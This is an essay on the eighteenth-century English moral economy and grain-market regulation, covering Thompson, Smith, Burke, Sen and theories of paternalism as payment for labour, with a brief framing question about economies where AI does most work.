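# The moral economy and the end of paternalist obligations to the poor

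## Grain, bread and the duties of rulers in eighteenth-century England

The moral economy is a historian's name for a belief common among working people in eighteenth-century England that everyone who grew, sold, milled or baked food owed duties to the people who ate it. E. P. Thompson (1991) gave the fullest account of the idea in *Customs in Common*, in an essay first published in 1971. Landowners and magistrates acknowledged many of the same duties, at least in bad years, and old laws supported them. By the 1840s almost all of those laws were gone. Why the powerful honoured these duties is disputed. They may have shared the belief, thought it sound policy for feeding the country, acted in return for labour, or wanted to prevent riots. The answer bears on what they would do for people whose work they no longer needed, as could happen in an economy where artificial intelligence does most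 of the work.

Bread was central because labourers ate so much of it. In a year of high prices it could take more than half of a family's weekly money. The household budgets that David Davies and Sir Frederick Eden collected in the 1790s, when prices were high, average 53 per cent on bread and other cereal food. The economic historians E. H. Phelps Brown and S. V. Hopkins allowed only 20 per cent in their long series of living costs. Thompson suspects that both figures are right for their own conditions, because when bread prices rose, families went on buying bread and cut out everything else. A pamphleteer wrote in 1758 that a poor man in a normal year spent half of each shilling on bread and half on coarse meat and vegetables, but in a dear year spent the whole shilling on bread.

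People were also reluctant to switch to cheaper grain. About two-thirds of the population ate wheat by 1790, and many labourers insisted that they could not do a day's work on anything coarser. In December 1800 Parliament forbade millers to make any flour but wholemeal. Women at Horsham in Sussex cut a miller's sifting cloth to pieces, and Parliament repealed the Act within two months.

### The regulated market

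Grain passed from farmers to dealers, millers and bakers, and each could take a little more than his share. Thompson draws on statute, common law and custom to reconstruct a model of how they were supposed to behave. In this model, the farmer brought his corn in bulk to the local "pitching" market, where the sacks stood in open view. He could not sell the crop while it was still growing or keep it in the barn in the hope of a better price. Nobody could buy or sell until a bell rang. Only the poor could buy at first, and they bought grain, flour or meal in small lots while officials watched the weights and measures. When they had what they needed, a second bell rang and the larger dealers, who had to hold a licence, could buy the rest.

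The law protected this arrangement by banning three practices. Forestalling was buying goods before they reached the market, regrating was buying in a market to resell there or in one nearby, and engrossing was buying up stocks to hold them. Parliament codified the rules against them under Edward VI, in the mid-sixteenth century. Dealers could not buy by sample, buy standing crops, or resell at a profit in the same market within three months. All these rules were meant to have growers sell directly to consumers, with as few middlemen as possible.

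The model was an ideal, but some towns still enforced parts of it at the end of the century. At Preston in 1795, only townspeople could buy between eight and nine in the morning. Outsiders could buy from nine, and sellers could not take unsold goods away before one o'clock, except fish. In the same year, the authorities at Exeter barred hucksters and retailers from the market until noon. Manchester's manorial court had earlier fined sellers who started before the bell, in 1734, 1737 and 1748. William Wyat, fined in 1748, had announced that he would sell at any time of day, whatever the lord of the manor thought.

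Policing of this kind mostly caught small market traders, and seldom the merchants who could move the price of wheat. The goods in Manchester's forestalling cases were butter, cheese, fish, fruit and fowls, and very rarely wheat or oats. J. S. Girdler, a Middlesex magistrate who campaigned against speculators in 1796 and 1800, won convictions over gains of ten or fifteen shillings. Exceptions included the prosecutions of a large dealer in oats and another in hops around 1800.

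### The Assize of Bread

In the paternalist model, millers and bakers were servants of the community who worked for a fair allowance. A poor family could buy its own grain, carry it to the mill, leave the miller a customary share as his toll, and bake at home. Where people bought their bread ready-made, as in London and the larger towns, the Assize of Bread fixed the weight or price of a loaf according to the current price of wheat, with an allowance for baking.

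English kings had issued versions of the Assize of Bread since the twelfth century, and historians usually date the statute itself to 1266. A loaf always cost a farthing (a quarter of a penny), a halfpenny or a penny, and its size changed with the price of wheat. Legislators stated its weight in pounds, shillings and pence because a silver penny was also a unit of weight, with twelve pence to the shilling and twenty shillings to the pound. In the text reproduced in the Medieval Sourcebook's *The Assizes of Bread, Beer, & Lucrum Pistoris*, a farthing loaf of good white bread must weigh £4 10s 8d when a quarter of wheat (eight bushels) sells for 18d. The blog post *English Bread Regulations* (jefftk, 2020) converts that weight to about three and a half modern pounds.

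Ross (1956) showed in *The Assize of Bread* that the table follows a simple rule. If *p* is the price of a quarter of wheat in shillings and *w* is the weight of the farthing white loaf in shillings, then *w* × *p* = 136, so the loaf weighs half as much when the price of wheat doubles. At 18d a quarter, *p* is 1.5 and *w* is 90⅔, which is £4 10s 8d.

| Price of wheat per quarter | Weight of farthing white loaf | *p* × *w*, in shillings |
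|---|---|---|
| 12d | £6 16s 0d | 1 × 136 = 136 |
| 18d | £4 10s 8d | 1.5 × 90⅔ = 136 |
| 24d | £3 8s 0d | 2 × 68 = 136 |
| 36d | £2 5s 4d | 3 × 45⅓ = 136 |

The last row follows the rule. The statute book instead gives the loaf a weight of 48s when wheat is at 36d. Medieval clerks often made mistakes in long division, but the same figure appears on an older scale, on which the loaf lost a shilling in weight for every penny that wheat went up. Ross takes the agreement as a sign that the two tables had some connection.

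The statute also fixed what a baker could gain on each quarter of wheat. He had fourpence profit, the bran and two loaves, plus about sevenpence for his costs: twopence for wood, three-halfpence for three servants, and smaller sums for two lads, salt, yeast, a candle and the sifting cloth. These fixed amounts are hard to reconcile with the table. A quarter of wheat makes roughly the same quantity of bread whatever its price, so a baker's takings rose in proportion to the price of wheat. If he took 15d for the bread from a 12d quarter, he would take 30d for the bread from a 24d quarter, and his margin would double from 3d to 6d although his wood and salt cost no more than before. When wheat was cheap, his margin shrank in the same way. Historians long treated such inconsistencies as bad drafting. Davis (2005), in *Baking for the common good*, argues instead that the legislators' reasoning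 suited the way people actually sold bread, but concedes that one basic flaw remained.

Parliament replaced the medieval table in 1709, and later Acts changed the details. Magistrates looked up the market price of wheat, added an allowance for the baker and published the result. Ballard's *The Assize of Bread at Oxford, 1794–1820* (1907) collects the notices from the local newspaper. In January 1800, with wheat at 12s 6d a bushel and "a due allowance made to the baker", a peck loaf of ordinary household bread, which weighed over seventeen pounds, cost four shillings. The authorities could be hard on bakers. At Oxford the University set the Assize, and in November 1801 bakers complained that it had reckoned wheat at 7s 9d a bushel when the true average was nearer 8s 5d, costing them 3s 4d on every sack of flour. A baker whose loaves were twenty ounces short in 1795 paid a fine of £5, and in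 1801 the poor of one parish received another baker's underweight bread.

The Assize of Bread could not control the price of wheat. It set the price of bread according to the market price of grain, and it did not apply to millers, who might by now be large dealers in flour and malt. Ballard's figures show that the Oxford peck loaf cost 2s in August 1798, 7s in March 1801 and 2s 5d the following October. The Assize was working as intended throughout this period. It stopped bakers from raising prices beyond what the shortage caused, but customers still paid for the rise in the price of wheat.

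The Assize of Bread was still useful. Even Charles Smith, an able advocate of free trade in corn, wanted to keep it in large towns, so that people could be sure the baker was asking no more than the magistrates thought reasonable. But it held down the profit on the coarser loaf in particular, so bakers had reason to make little of it and to make it badly, which helped push poor customers towards more expensive white bread.

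### Orders for years of dearth

In a bad harvest year the government went much further. In January 1587 the Privy Council, the monarch's inner circle of ministers, issued the earliest printed emergency code, *Orders deuised by the especiall commandement of the Queenes Maiestie*, which it reissued and revised for more than forty years. Historians call the series the Book of Orders. The 1595 version, *A New Charge given by the Queen's commandment*, describes the procedure step by step.

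The justices of each county divided it among themselves and summoned about thirty-six substantial inhabitants in each district, with as few big corn farmers among them as possible. These men went from house to house. In every household that had corn, they recorded the number of mouths, the acres it meant to sow, the grain in its barns and the bargains it had already made. They were to exempt nobody, not even the justices. Each household could keep enough for food and drink until the next harvest, and enough for seed. The owner had to send the rest to market in weekly instalments and sell it by the half-quarter, by the bushel or in smaller lots. Whatever he failed to sell stayed in the town until the next market day. Licensed dealers, bakers and brewers had to wait until two hours after the market was fully under way. A farmer who refused to answer questions could go to gaol until he answered.

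The orders were more cautious about price. At least one justice had to stay in the market for as long as it was open and obtain cheap corn for the poor by "earnest persuasion". Preachers were to urge the rich to sell below the going rate. Justices could set a price themselves only where they found hoarded barley. In 1586 the council had allowed magistrates to set prices for every kind of grain, and Charles I's *Orders appointed by His Maiestie to be straitly obserued* of 1630 ends with a similar threat that the king would have reasonable prices set if the owners of corn did not comply. By then he had already stopped exports. Cooper's *Social Condition of Sussex in 1631–1632* records that the council had written to every county that June to warn that grain was doing badly enough for a dearth to follow.

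The orders of 1595 protected the poor but disciplined them too, sending the idle to houses of correction and "sturdy" beggars to prison without bail. They also barred clothiers who had made money in good times from closing in bad times and leaving their workers with nothing.

The system fell into disrepair during the civil wars of the 1640s, but people remembered it. A London bookseller republished the Elizabethan rules in 1662 as *Seasonable Orders Offered from former Precedents*, promising that they would lower the price of corn, and another reprint followed in 1758, a year or so after a run of food riots. The government returned to the old market laws whenever prices soared. In 1709, 1740, 1756 and 1766 the Privy Council had proclamations posted against forestallers and similar offenders, in a Gothic type that few could read. Parliament repealed the statutes against forestalling in 1772,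 yet in the scarcity of 1795 Lord Kenyon, the chief justice, declared it still an offence at common law. Manchester had appointed three or four officers a year to prevent forestalling, but it appointed seven in 1795, fifteen in 1796 and sixteen in 1797.

Thompson thinks these revivals served mainly to signal to the poor that the authorities were on their side. He also notes that they helped keep anger on dealers and away from farmers and landlords, and some magistrates seem to have been content to let this happen. Either reading implies that magistrates expected the poor to know the old rules and care about them.

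### Sale by sample

In ordinary years the grain trade had long been departing from the paternalist model, most clearly through sale by sample. Instead of carting his crop to town, a farmer put a handful of grain in a bag or handkerchief, showed it to a dealer or miller, agreed a price for the whole lot, and delivered it straight from the barn. This saved everyone trouble, and a Yorkshire farmer described the practice as early as 1641. Daniel Defoe's account of the corn trade in the 1720s has led many historians to suppose that it was universal by then.

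Complaints show how unevenly the move away from selling grain in the open market spread. Poor people at Stony Stratford in Buckinghamshire petitioned in 1710 that farmers were selling at their barn doors. A pamphleteer of 1718 remembered towns where a hundred loads or more had come in on market day and where grass now grew in the market-place. Some farmers, he said, still brought in a single load to keep up appearances and get a price set. At Chippenham in 1766, a gentleman's agent went round the loaded carts just after the bell and was told at each one that the corn was already sold. In 1772 a writer from Dorchester reported that the big farmers would not sell less than forty bushels at a time, which no labourer could afford. By then the old pitching markets hardly mattered in most of the South and Midlands, but labourers in Leeds were still protesting against sale by sample in 1795.

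Once farmers sold by sample instead of bringing their grain to market, the poor could no longer buy small lots direct from the grower, or see how much grain there was and what it fetched. They bought from shops instead, at higher prices. The governing class was undecided about whether to stop this. In 1756 the Privy Council ordered farmers to bring their corn to open market and stop selling by sample at home, on pain of severe penalties. Ten years later the magistrates of Surrey asked whether buying by sample was still an offence, and the reply from London was that the Secretary of State had no authority to interpret the law. The government had good reason to avoid the question, because big towns outside the corn counties depended on grain brought in by middlemen, and strict enforcement would have left them without bread.

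### Paternalism and some related terms

Paternalism means rule in which superiors owe protection and relief to inferiors, who owe deference and service in return. A justice who stands in the market to persuade sellers to lower the price of barley is a paternalist in this sense. Thompson used the word with some reluctance. He objected that it describes society from the landowner's point of view and implies a family warmth that may never have existed; writers in almost every century have placed the good old landlord a generation or two before their own. To show how little the word can explain by itself, he compared accounts of two landed gentlemen, an English squire and a slave-owner in colonial Brazil, each of them judge, patron and provider to everyone around him.

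A customary price is the price a community considers fair from past practice, even when scarcity would let sellers charge more. People could feel that sellers had broken it even when the stated price stayed the same. In Hampshire in the 1790s, sellers switched from a nine-gallon bushel to the standard eight-gallon one in a rising market, and the poor paid the old price for less corn.

The subsistence norm is the belief that everyone in a community has a claim to enough to live on, and that this claim comes before anybody's profit. The Book of Orders comes close to stating it. Households that grew corn kept what they needed for food and seed, then the poor bought in small lots, and only then could dealers buy. The norm set a minimum for everyone but did not require equality, so the gentry could eat as well as ever.

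Mutual dependence means that the rich need something from the poor, such as labour, rent, service or peace, and the poor need something from the rich. An anonymous pamphleteer argued from this idea in 1768 that a farmer who claimed the right to do as he liked with his own corn was claiming "the liberty of a savage" and had no title to the protection that society gave his property. Some lords of manors also had a financial motive for defending the poor. They owned the tolls of the local market and lost money on each sack that a farmer sold by sample at his barn door, so a lord who denounced the dealers on behalf of the poor could also be defending his own income.

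## The view that free markets feed the poor better

By the 1770s many educated people believed that the old market laws made bread scarcer. In 1772 the House of Commons agreed without dissent to bring in the bill that repealed the statutes against forestalling. The repeal was based on political economy, which here meant leaving the grain trade unregulated. Adam Smith made the best-known case for this in the "Digression concerning the Corn Trade and Corn Laws" in Book IV of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). Like the paternalists, he wanted people to have bread until the next harvest, but he argued that their methods defeated that purpose. If he was right, a magistrate who stopped enforcing the old rules was looking after the poor by better means, and there is less to explain about why the powerful gave up those duties.

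### Smith's argument

A harvest has to last a year. If the crop is a tenth short, but bread stays at its usual price and people go on eating at the usual rate, the grain runs out about five weeks before the next harvest. Someone has to make people eat less from the autumn onwards, and Smith argued that corn dealers do this by raising the price early.

The dealer does this out of self-interest, which Smith thought also kept him close to the right price. If he asks too much, people buy too little, and he is left with corn that spoils or that he must sell cheaply when the new crop comes in. If he asks too little, he sells out early and misses the higher price later, and the public goes from hardship in winter to famine in summer. Smith compared him to a ship's master who cuts the crew's rations when he sees that provisions will run short. A greedy dealer might raise the price more than the shortage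 required, but Smith thought this a small harm compared with running out, and one that would hurt the dealer most.

This depends on competition. A single company that owned the whole crop might profit by destroying part of it, as people said the Dutch did with spices in the Moluccas. Smith thought nobody could control the corn crop this way. Buying it all would cost more than a few rich men could pay, and the thousands of farmers who grew it were scattered across the country and could never meet to fix a price. A dealer who found he had more than he could sell by the summer would cut his price at once, because holding out would only help his rivals.

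Smith used the same reasoning to defend the forestaller, who bought corn to resell it in the same market. He would do this only if he expected the price to rise. If he was wrong he lost money, but if he was right he made people feel the shortage a little sooner and so a little less severely. Smith compared the popular fear of forestallers to the fear of witches, and expected it to fade in the same way once the law stopped encouraging it. He may have borrowed the comparison, which Thompson found in a pamphlet of 1766.

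Smith's case against price controls is the most important step in this argument. He argued that when a government orders dealers to sell at a price it considers reasonable, they may keep their corn at home, and people can go hungry even at the start of the season. If the dealers obey, people buy at the low price, eat too fast and run out before the season ends. Smith concluded that dearth came from bad seasons, or occasionally from war, and that the only cause of famine had ever been "the violence of government" in trying to cure a dearth. His example was the recent famine in Bengal, which he thought the East India Company's restraints on the rice trade had perhaps helped to cause. Officials in British India later cited his pages as their reason for leaving the grain trade alone during famines.

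Smith also thought that the old laws reduced the amount of corn that farmers grew. By keeping out middlemen, they forced the farmer to be a shopkeeper as well. He had to keep part of his capital in his barns all year to supply small buyers, instead of selling the whole crop to a merchant and spending the money on cattle and labour. Smith did not think the merchant's large profits in bad years showed that he was cheating anyone. The merchant usually contracted with farmers for several years at an average price, about 28 shillings for a quarter of wheat, so he gained when prices were high and lost in other years. Smith pointed out that few people made a great fortune in the trade.

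Smith allowed exceptions to free trade in corn for exports. An exporter's interest could conflict with the public's, since he might ship corn from a country with a dearth to a neighbour with a famine. A Swiss canton or a small Italian state might sometimes have to stop him, though England or France hardly ever would. Smith also conceded that people cared so much about food, as they did about religion, that governments had to give way to their prejudices to keep the peace.

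### Burke and the duty to provide

Smith argued that interference with the grain trade did harm. Edmund Burke, in *Thoughts and Details on Scarcity*, went further and denied that feeding people was a government's business at all. He was a farmer as well as a politician, and had pressed for the repeal of 1772. The harvest of 1795 was poor, and Berkshire magistrates had agreed at Speenhamland to make up low wages from the poor rates on a scale tied to the price of corn. Burke wrote to the prime minister, William Pitt, that November to argue against such schemes. His executors published the memorandum in 1800.

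"To provide for us in our necessities is not in the power of Government," Edmund Burke wrote. He argued that the rich were so few that if the poor cut all their throats and shared out everything they consumed in a year, the labourers would not get one supper of bread and cheese each. That may be true, but it does not follow that relief is impossible. Relief in a dearth only has to move some bread, for some months, to the families who cannot buy any. The Berkshire magistrates had already started doing this.

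Burke's practical objections were better. He feared that asking farmers how much corn they held, as the Elizabethan orders had done, would lead to seizing it. He argued that if the state bought grain for public granaries quickly, it would drive up the price, and if it bought slowly, it would change nothing. The Pope's granaries, he said, kept Rome quiet but ruined the countryside, which had to supply them at a fixed price. He also thought that people who had learned to look to the government for bread would blame it at the first shortage. Burke was not wholly consistent in opposing intervention, since he accepted bounties for merchants who imported corn.

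Burke asked what should happen to a labourer whose wages could not keep him alive. He answered that such a man had no claim under the rules of commerce and came within "the jurisdiction of mercy". He considered charity a binding duty on every Christian, but he thought each giver could decide how much to give and to whom, and that the magistrate had no part in it. This conclusion does not follow from Smith's account of dealers, because a parish can give a hungry family money without interfering with the price of corn.

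### The dispute over Thompson's reading

Thompson wrote in 1971 that the new political economy was "disinfested of intrusive moral imperatives". Earlier pamphleteers had asked what a farmer or dealer owed his neighbours, but Smith's theory of the grain trade left that question out. Several scholars thought Thompson's description unfair.

The economic historian A. W. Coats objected in 1972 that Smith's economics rested on the moral philosophy of the Enlightenment, and that Thompson had accepted modern economists' claim to practise a value-free science. Thompson answered that he had never doubted Smith's good will and had said so in a footnote, where he added that "intention is a bad measure of ideological interest and of historical consequences". Smith could sincerely believe that free trade would make food cheap, and others could still use his theory to excuse profiteering.

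Dixon and Wilson (2004), in *Political Economy and the Historians*, developed Coats's objection. On their account, political economists wanted to make society more moral. They thought that free people who directed their own affairs would behave better than people controlled by a corrupt aristocracy, and some of the radicals whom Thompson admired agreed with them. Richard Price, who defended the American and French revolutions, tied liberty to commerce and low taxes. Thomas Paine said outright that he supported both commerce and the poor. This is good evidence that Thompson overstated the difference between radicals and economists. However, it is evidence of what writers hoped for, and we can learn little from it about what happened when corn was short.

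Coats, like Dixon and Wilson, seems right that Smith had moral reasons for his theory. But the theory changed which moral questions people could ask. Under the older rules, a magistrate could ask whether a particular dealer was charging a fair price. Smith thought the answer did not matter, because the dealer served the public whether he meant to or not.

The historian Elizabeth Fox-Genovese made a different complaint in 1973. She said that paternalism and free-market doctrine both belonged to ruling classes, that both could claim to be moral, and that Thompson tended to romanticise the paternalists. She argued that market society had brought horrors, but also freedom of choice, the right to better oneself and, in time, a say in politics. Thompson did not dispute that these were goods. He replied that his essay was only about how markets supplied people with food when it was scarce, and that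 the people who took part in eighteenth-century food riots already bought and sold like everybody else.

Istvan Hont and Michael Ignatieff, historians of political thought, published the most ambitious criticism of Thompson in 1983. They argued that paternalists and political economists both wanted the poor to have enough to eat and disagreed only about the means. Thompson thought that this left out his main interest, how the ideas worked among farmers, dealers and customers. He also noted that they admitted Smith gave the property of farmers and merchants almost absolute priority over the needs of the poor. Other economists shared Smith's aim without giving property that priority. Sir James Steuart, writing before Smith, wanted public granaries that would sell grain in bad years, and Diderot called it a "cannibal principle" to put property before need in a famine.

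Hont and Ignatieff also held that Smith was responding to French debates about freeing the grain trade, which were going on when he visited Paris in 1765 and 1766, and paying little attention to English or Scottish crowds. Thompson accepted that French thinkers had influenced Smith. But Smith claimed to have held his views on free trade since 1749, the digression is almost entirely about English laws and practices, and the only authority it cites is an English writer, Charles Smith. The doctrine's origin matters more for Smith's biography than for understanding its effects on the poor.

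Their last and more important argument was that Smith was writing about dearth, and accepted that in a real famine "grave necessity" overrode the ordinary rules. They cited his remark that a government may be pardoned for setting aside the farmer's right to sell where he likes "only in cases of the most urgent necessity". Thompson called this a brief saving clause followed by a long silence. The text supports Thompson. Smith's remark is about bans on exports, and he adds that the price at which a ban takes effect should always be very high. He offers no such exception for fixing prices or forcing sales at home.

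British ministers read the digression and acted on it. Whether the results were bad for the poor depends on how grain markets worked in practice.

### How well grain markets worked

Historians can test Smith's theory against old price records. If dealers are free to move grain, prices in two towns should not differ by much more than the cost of carrying it between them. If dealers store grain sensibly, the price should jump when people learn that the harvest is bad, and then rise only enough to cover storage, spoilage and interest.

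Karl Gunnar Persson tested how closely prices in different European towns moved together between 1500 and 1900, and how quickly gaps between them closed. He concluded that early grain markets worked badly. Each region depended heavily on its own harvests, prices swung sharply, and governments had good reason to regulate. Controls became unnecessary only when cheaper transport connected the markets. On this view, Smith's argument about trade between regions was more accurate for the nineteenth century than for the earlier centuries from which he drew his claim that only governments caused famines.

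Cormac Ó Gráda studied prices during famines, including the French famines of 1693–94 and 1709–10, and found that markets worked about as well as in ordinary years. This counts against the popular belief that hoarders and speculators turned shortages into famines. It is also uncomfortable for Smith's admirers, because huge numbers of people died in France while the markets were working normally.

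Burke sold his wheat from the harvest of 1794 for £14 a load, which he thought reasonable given the national crop he expected. By the end of the season he could have sold the same sort of grain for thirty guineas, or £31 10s. He wrote that farmers and dealers had both misjudged the crop, partly because the harvest came in a month early and nobody noticed how little was left from the year before. Since the price more than doubled within the season, it had been too low at the start, and people ate too fast in the autumn. Smith expected this mistake from magistrates, but here it happened in a market where nobody had fixed the price.

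In 1800 a group of Birmingham gentlemen found out how hard it was to judge the market. Hostile crowds had driven the town's largest miller out of business, and the gentlemen rented his mill to keep the town supplied. One of them, afraid that Birmingham would run out, bought a large cargo of Baltic wheat at Hull. The price then rose so far that they made an embarrassing profit, even though they sold flour to the poor for less than the ordinary dealers did. They renewed the lease to give some of the profit back, but the price fell and they lost all of it, along with their capital. Smith was right that a dealer who guesses wrong loses money, but he also relied on dealers to know better than anyone else how much corn there was, and in wartime they were often guessing.

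The evidence on price controls is mixed as well. Roger Wells, who wrote the fullest study of the English dearths of 1795–96 and 1800–01, sided largely with Smith. He argued that forced prices and riots frightened off suppliers, which emptied the markets and led to more riots. Thompson agreed with Wells that the crowds who stopped grain from moving by road and water in the summer of 1795 could have starved Birmingham, Nottingham and Leicester, though they did not. He found little support for the rest of Wells's argument. A farmer who sold in the local town needed its customers and usually had to come back. Wells also claimed, based on one anecdote from Oxfordshire, that the Assize of Bread caused havoc. Wendy Thwaites, who studied the Oxford Assize through the whole century, found that it may have raised the price of bread slightly in normal years and held down the rise in years of dearth.

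Smith's claim that free trade was the only way to prevent famine goes too far. Thompson cites eighteenth-century China as a case where officials managed food supplies successfully. The Qing state used trade, but it also kept public granaries, lent to people in need, discouraged hoarding and improved the canals and roads used to move grain.

### The Flour War

France tried Smith's policy before he published it. In 1763 and 1764 the royal government freed the internal grain trade and then allowed exports. Harvests failed, prices rose, and in 1770 ministers restored the controls. Anne-Robert-Jacques Turgot, an economist who became finance minister in 1774, freed the internal trade again that September, just after another poor harvest.

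By early May 1775 a four-pound loaf in Paris cost fourteen sous, up from the usual eight or nine. Riots had broken out in the market towns north of the capital at the end of April and spread within days through the grain country around it, reaching Versailles on 2 May and Paris on 3 May. In many places crowds seized grain or flour and sold it at what they considered a fair price, which is why people called the episode the Flour War. Turgot sent in about 25,000 troops, and the government hanged two rioters. The disturbances soon died down, but Turgot lost office the next year and his successors restored some of the controls.

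Free trade did not starve anyone in 1775. The harvest was bad, prices would have risen under the old rules too, and there was no famine. Supporters of free trade could say that the reform never had a fair trial, and that riots and the threat of riots kept grain off the roads. But any such reform will sooner or later meet a bad harvest, and the benefits Smith promised were slow to arrive. Merchants needed years to build up stocks and connections, while a labourer had to buy bread that week. In the meantime, the government had to use an army to keep order.

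Turgot believed firmly in free trade but knew that it was not enough. As the king's administrator in the Limousin, a poor region of central France, he kept the grain trade free during the dearth of 1770–71, but he also set up public works for people without wages. He ordered landowners to feed their sharecroppers until the next harvest, a requirement close to the old paternalist duty.

### Food and purchasing power

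The economist Amartya Sen explained why such measures are needed. In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), which Thompson drew on for his reply to his critics, Sen used the word "entitlement" for the ways a person can get food, whether by growing it, receiving it from an employer, or buying it. Famine begins when those ways break down for some group of people, which can happen even when there is plenty of food nearby. A family that buys its bread can feed itself only if its income at least covers the price of a loaf times the number of loaves it needs.

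Suppose a weaver earns eight shillings a week and his family needs eight loaves, which cost four shillings at sixpence each. After a bad harvest the price rises to ninepence, and the family's bread costs six shillings. They can still eat, but they and their neighbours stop buying shoes and cloth, and the weaver's orders fall by half. He now earns four shillings, which buys five loaves, even if the baker has plenty. If people in the next county still have work, the dealer will make more money by sending his flour there.

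High prices therefore attract grain only to places where people have the money to pay them. Sen noted that hunger has "little market pull", and that in many famines merchants have exported food from the stricken region. He said Smith's proposition was about meeting market demand efficiently, and a person with no money adds nothing to that demand. In most of the twentieth-century famines Sen studied in Asia and Africa, a fall in the food supply could not by itself explain the deaths. He also found that a moderate harvest shortfall could lead to a very large shortfall in the food reaching the market, which Smith expected competition among dealers to prevent.

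The objection applies to eighteenth-century England. Thompson quotes Douglas Hay's estimate that in hard years perhaps 20 per cent of the population could not have bought enough bread without help, even if they had spent all their money on it. In a very hard year it could be 45 per cent. Smith's ship's master gives every sailor the same reduced ration, but a rise in price hardly affects what the rich eat, makes the artisan economise, and leaves the poorest with no ration. Smith partly acknowledged this when he wrote that high prices imposed thrift on everybody, but particularly on "the inferior ranks of people".

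Sen's argument is compatible with real shortages. Thompson accepted that the harvests of the 1790s fell short and that England might have faced famine without large imports. Giving money to the poor does not create grain. If the stock is fixed, the extra money pushes up the price, and better-off people have to eat less bread so that the poor can have some. A parish that makes up wages in a dearth does what the ship's master does, but through the market, so it needs dealers to bring the grain in and ratepayers who are willing to pay.

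Free trade in grain does a good deal for people who still earn. It moves corn to places that lack it, discourages everyone from eating the harvest too quickly, and avoids the empty markets that a badly set maximum price can cause. People with earnings pay more in a bad year and cut back on other things, and bad years become less severe as roads and shipping improve. People who have lost their earnings get none of this unless somebody gives them money or food. Smith does not say in his digression who that should be. Burke left it to private charity, Turgot used public works and the landowners' duty to their sharecroppers, and in England the parish provided most of the relief. All of them were thinking of a bad year, after which the weaver would have orders and could buy his own bread again.

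## The view that protection was payment for labour

Many landowners in the Limousin had reason to do what Turgot ordered anyway, because a landowner who let his sharecroppers starve in February had nobody to work his fields in March. Some social scientists explain the duties of the rich in general as an exchange, in which a patron, meaning a landlord or employer with people dependent on him, gives food, credit and protection in return for his clients' labour and obedience. If that is the whole explanation, he will stop giving when the labour is no longer worth what he gives for it.

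### Popkin's calculating villagers

The political scientist Samuel Popkin defended a version of this view in *The Rational Peasant* (1979), a study of rural Vietnam. He was arguing with James C. Scott, who had applied the idea of a moral economy to South-East Asia and held that peasants there judged landlords by whether the landlords left them enough to live on. Popkin assumed instead that each villager weighs what a choice is likely to bring him, in dealings with neighbours and landlords as much as in the market.

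People who think like this find it hard to insure each other. Suppose a village asks every household to put grain into a common store for bad years. A household close to hunger can hardly spare the grain and cannot be sure that the village will help when its own turn comes. So the need for insurance grows as life gets harder, but the supply shrinks, as Hartmann's *Subsistenzkrise und Rebellion* (1983) explains in a close summary of Popkin's argument. Villagers also have to agree on who is needy, and a man whose field lies behind a new dyke benefits whether or not he helped to build it. Popkin therefore expected families to rely on their own children, animals and land, and he thought that villages provided little insurance. Cochrane's *Thought Provokers* reproduces a passage in which Popkin mocks the romantic picture of village life, where sons who may have stayed with their fathers only to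 survive get credit for filial piety, and rich men who hid their wealth get credit for modesty.

Popkin wrote that patrons were "best seen as monopolists, not paternalists". A patron might supply land, credit and protection together to a client who could get none of them elsewhere. He had good reason to keep the client alive and fit for work because his own income depended on it. But he dealt with clients one at a time so that they could not bargain as a group, and he tried to keep them from gaining skills or contacts that would let them leave.

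Popkin's (1980) article *The rational peasant*, which shares the book's title, gives examples showing that many clients thought they could do better elsewhere. In Vietnam, independent Chinese traders offered smallholders a way to reach distant markets, and large landowners opposed the traders. When the French made new areas of Cochinchina, in the south of the country, habitable, there was a rush for land. In Europe, it was not uncommon for men to buy their way out of a lord's protection. These examples are weaker evidence about the poorest clients, since a man who could buy his freedom had money, and Popkin says that peasants fought for access to markets when they felt secure enough to try to better themselves.

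### The reply from Scott's side

Scott also saw peasants as calculating. The Nation (2024) describes his peasants as rational people who gave up larger harvests to avoid the risk of ruin and shared food as insurance. The economist Marcel Fafchamps, who set out to reconcile Scott's book with Popkin's, thought Popkin's criticism applied better to more dogmatic writers than to Scott, who had acknowledged the problem of people taking help without giving it. But Fafchamps (1992), in *Solidarity Networks in Preindustrial Societies*, still faulted Scott for not explaining how mutual insurance survived that problem.

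A better reply is that the calculation takes the tenants' moral expectations for granted. *Moral Economy in Its Place* says that Scott wanted to explain when peasants accept an elite's power and when they reject it, and that he thought their judgements changed sharply when their subsistence was at stake. Popkin can explain why a landlord gives his tenants something, but to know how much he has to give, the landlord must know what they would regard as a betrayal. Suppose that two landlords collect the full rent after a flood, as their leases allow. If tenants in one district expect a reduction in such years and tenants in the other never have, only the landlord in the first district loses his tenants' loyalty.

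Popkin replied that guaranteeing peasants' subsistence does not secure a patron their lasting loyalty, because they will fight for their independence when the market offers something better. This limits Scott's claim without refuting it. Beliefs about fairness determine what tenants regard as a broken promise, but tenants who can leave may do so even if no promise has been broken.

### Paternalism on the cotton plantations

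The economists Lee Alston and Joseph Ferrie worked out the fullest theory of protection as payment, using the American South between the Civil War and the 1960s. *The Economics of Paternalism* (Alston and Ferrie 1999) lists what many planters gave their tenants on top of a wage or a share of the crop, including housing, garden plots, fuel, credit, medical care, help in old age, support through a poor season, and intervention with the sheriff or the court when a tenant was in trouble. In return, planters expected years of loyal service and some deference.

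Alston and Ferrie (1993), in *Paternalism in Agricultural Labor Contracts in the U.S. South*, call this an implicit contract, an unwritten exchange that both sides keep because each gains more from continuing it than from breaking it. Workers, spread over many acres, had to weed cotton by hand for months and then pick it by hand. A planter who paid by the day also had to pay someone to watch them, and he could lose part of the crop if they left before the picking was finished. A tenant who counted on the planter to pay the doctor and support him through the winter had much to lose by working badly or leaving early, so the planter saved on supervision and on replacing workers.

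The most valuable benefit was protection from violence. Black workers in particular could not rely on the law, so they needed a powerful white man to speak for them. The planter could provide this easily. Alston and Ferrie, in *Labor Costs, Paternalism, and Loyalty in Southern Agriculture* (1985), remark that planters helped to maintain a discriminatory state and surely knew that it made their protection more valuable. Popkin's monopolist kept his clients from finding help elsewhere, but these planters also helped to maintain the danger their tenants faced.

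*An American Dilemma* (1944), by the Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal, gives some support to the theory. Myrdal reported that the landlords who took some care of their tenants were the ones who got and kept good tenants. He added that general standards were so low that being an exceptionally good planter was not expensive. The benefits worked as payment, but they may have been small.

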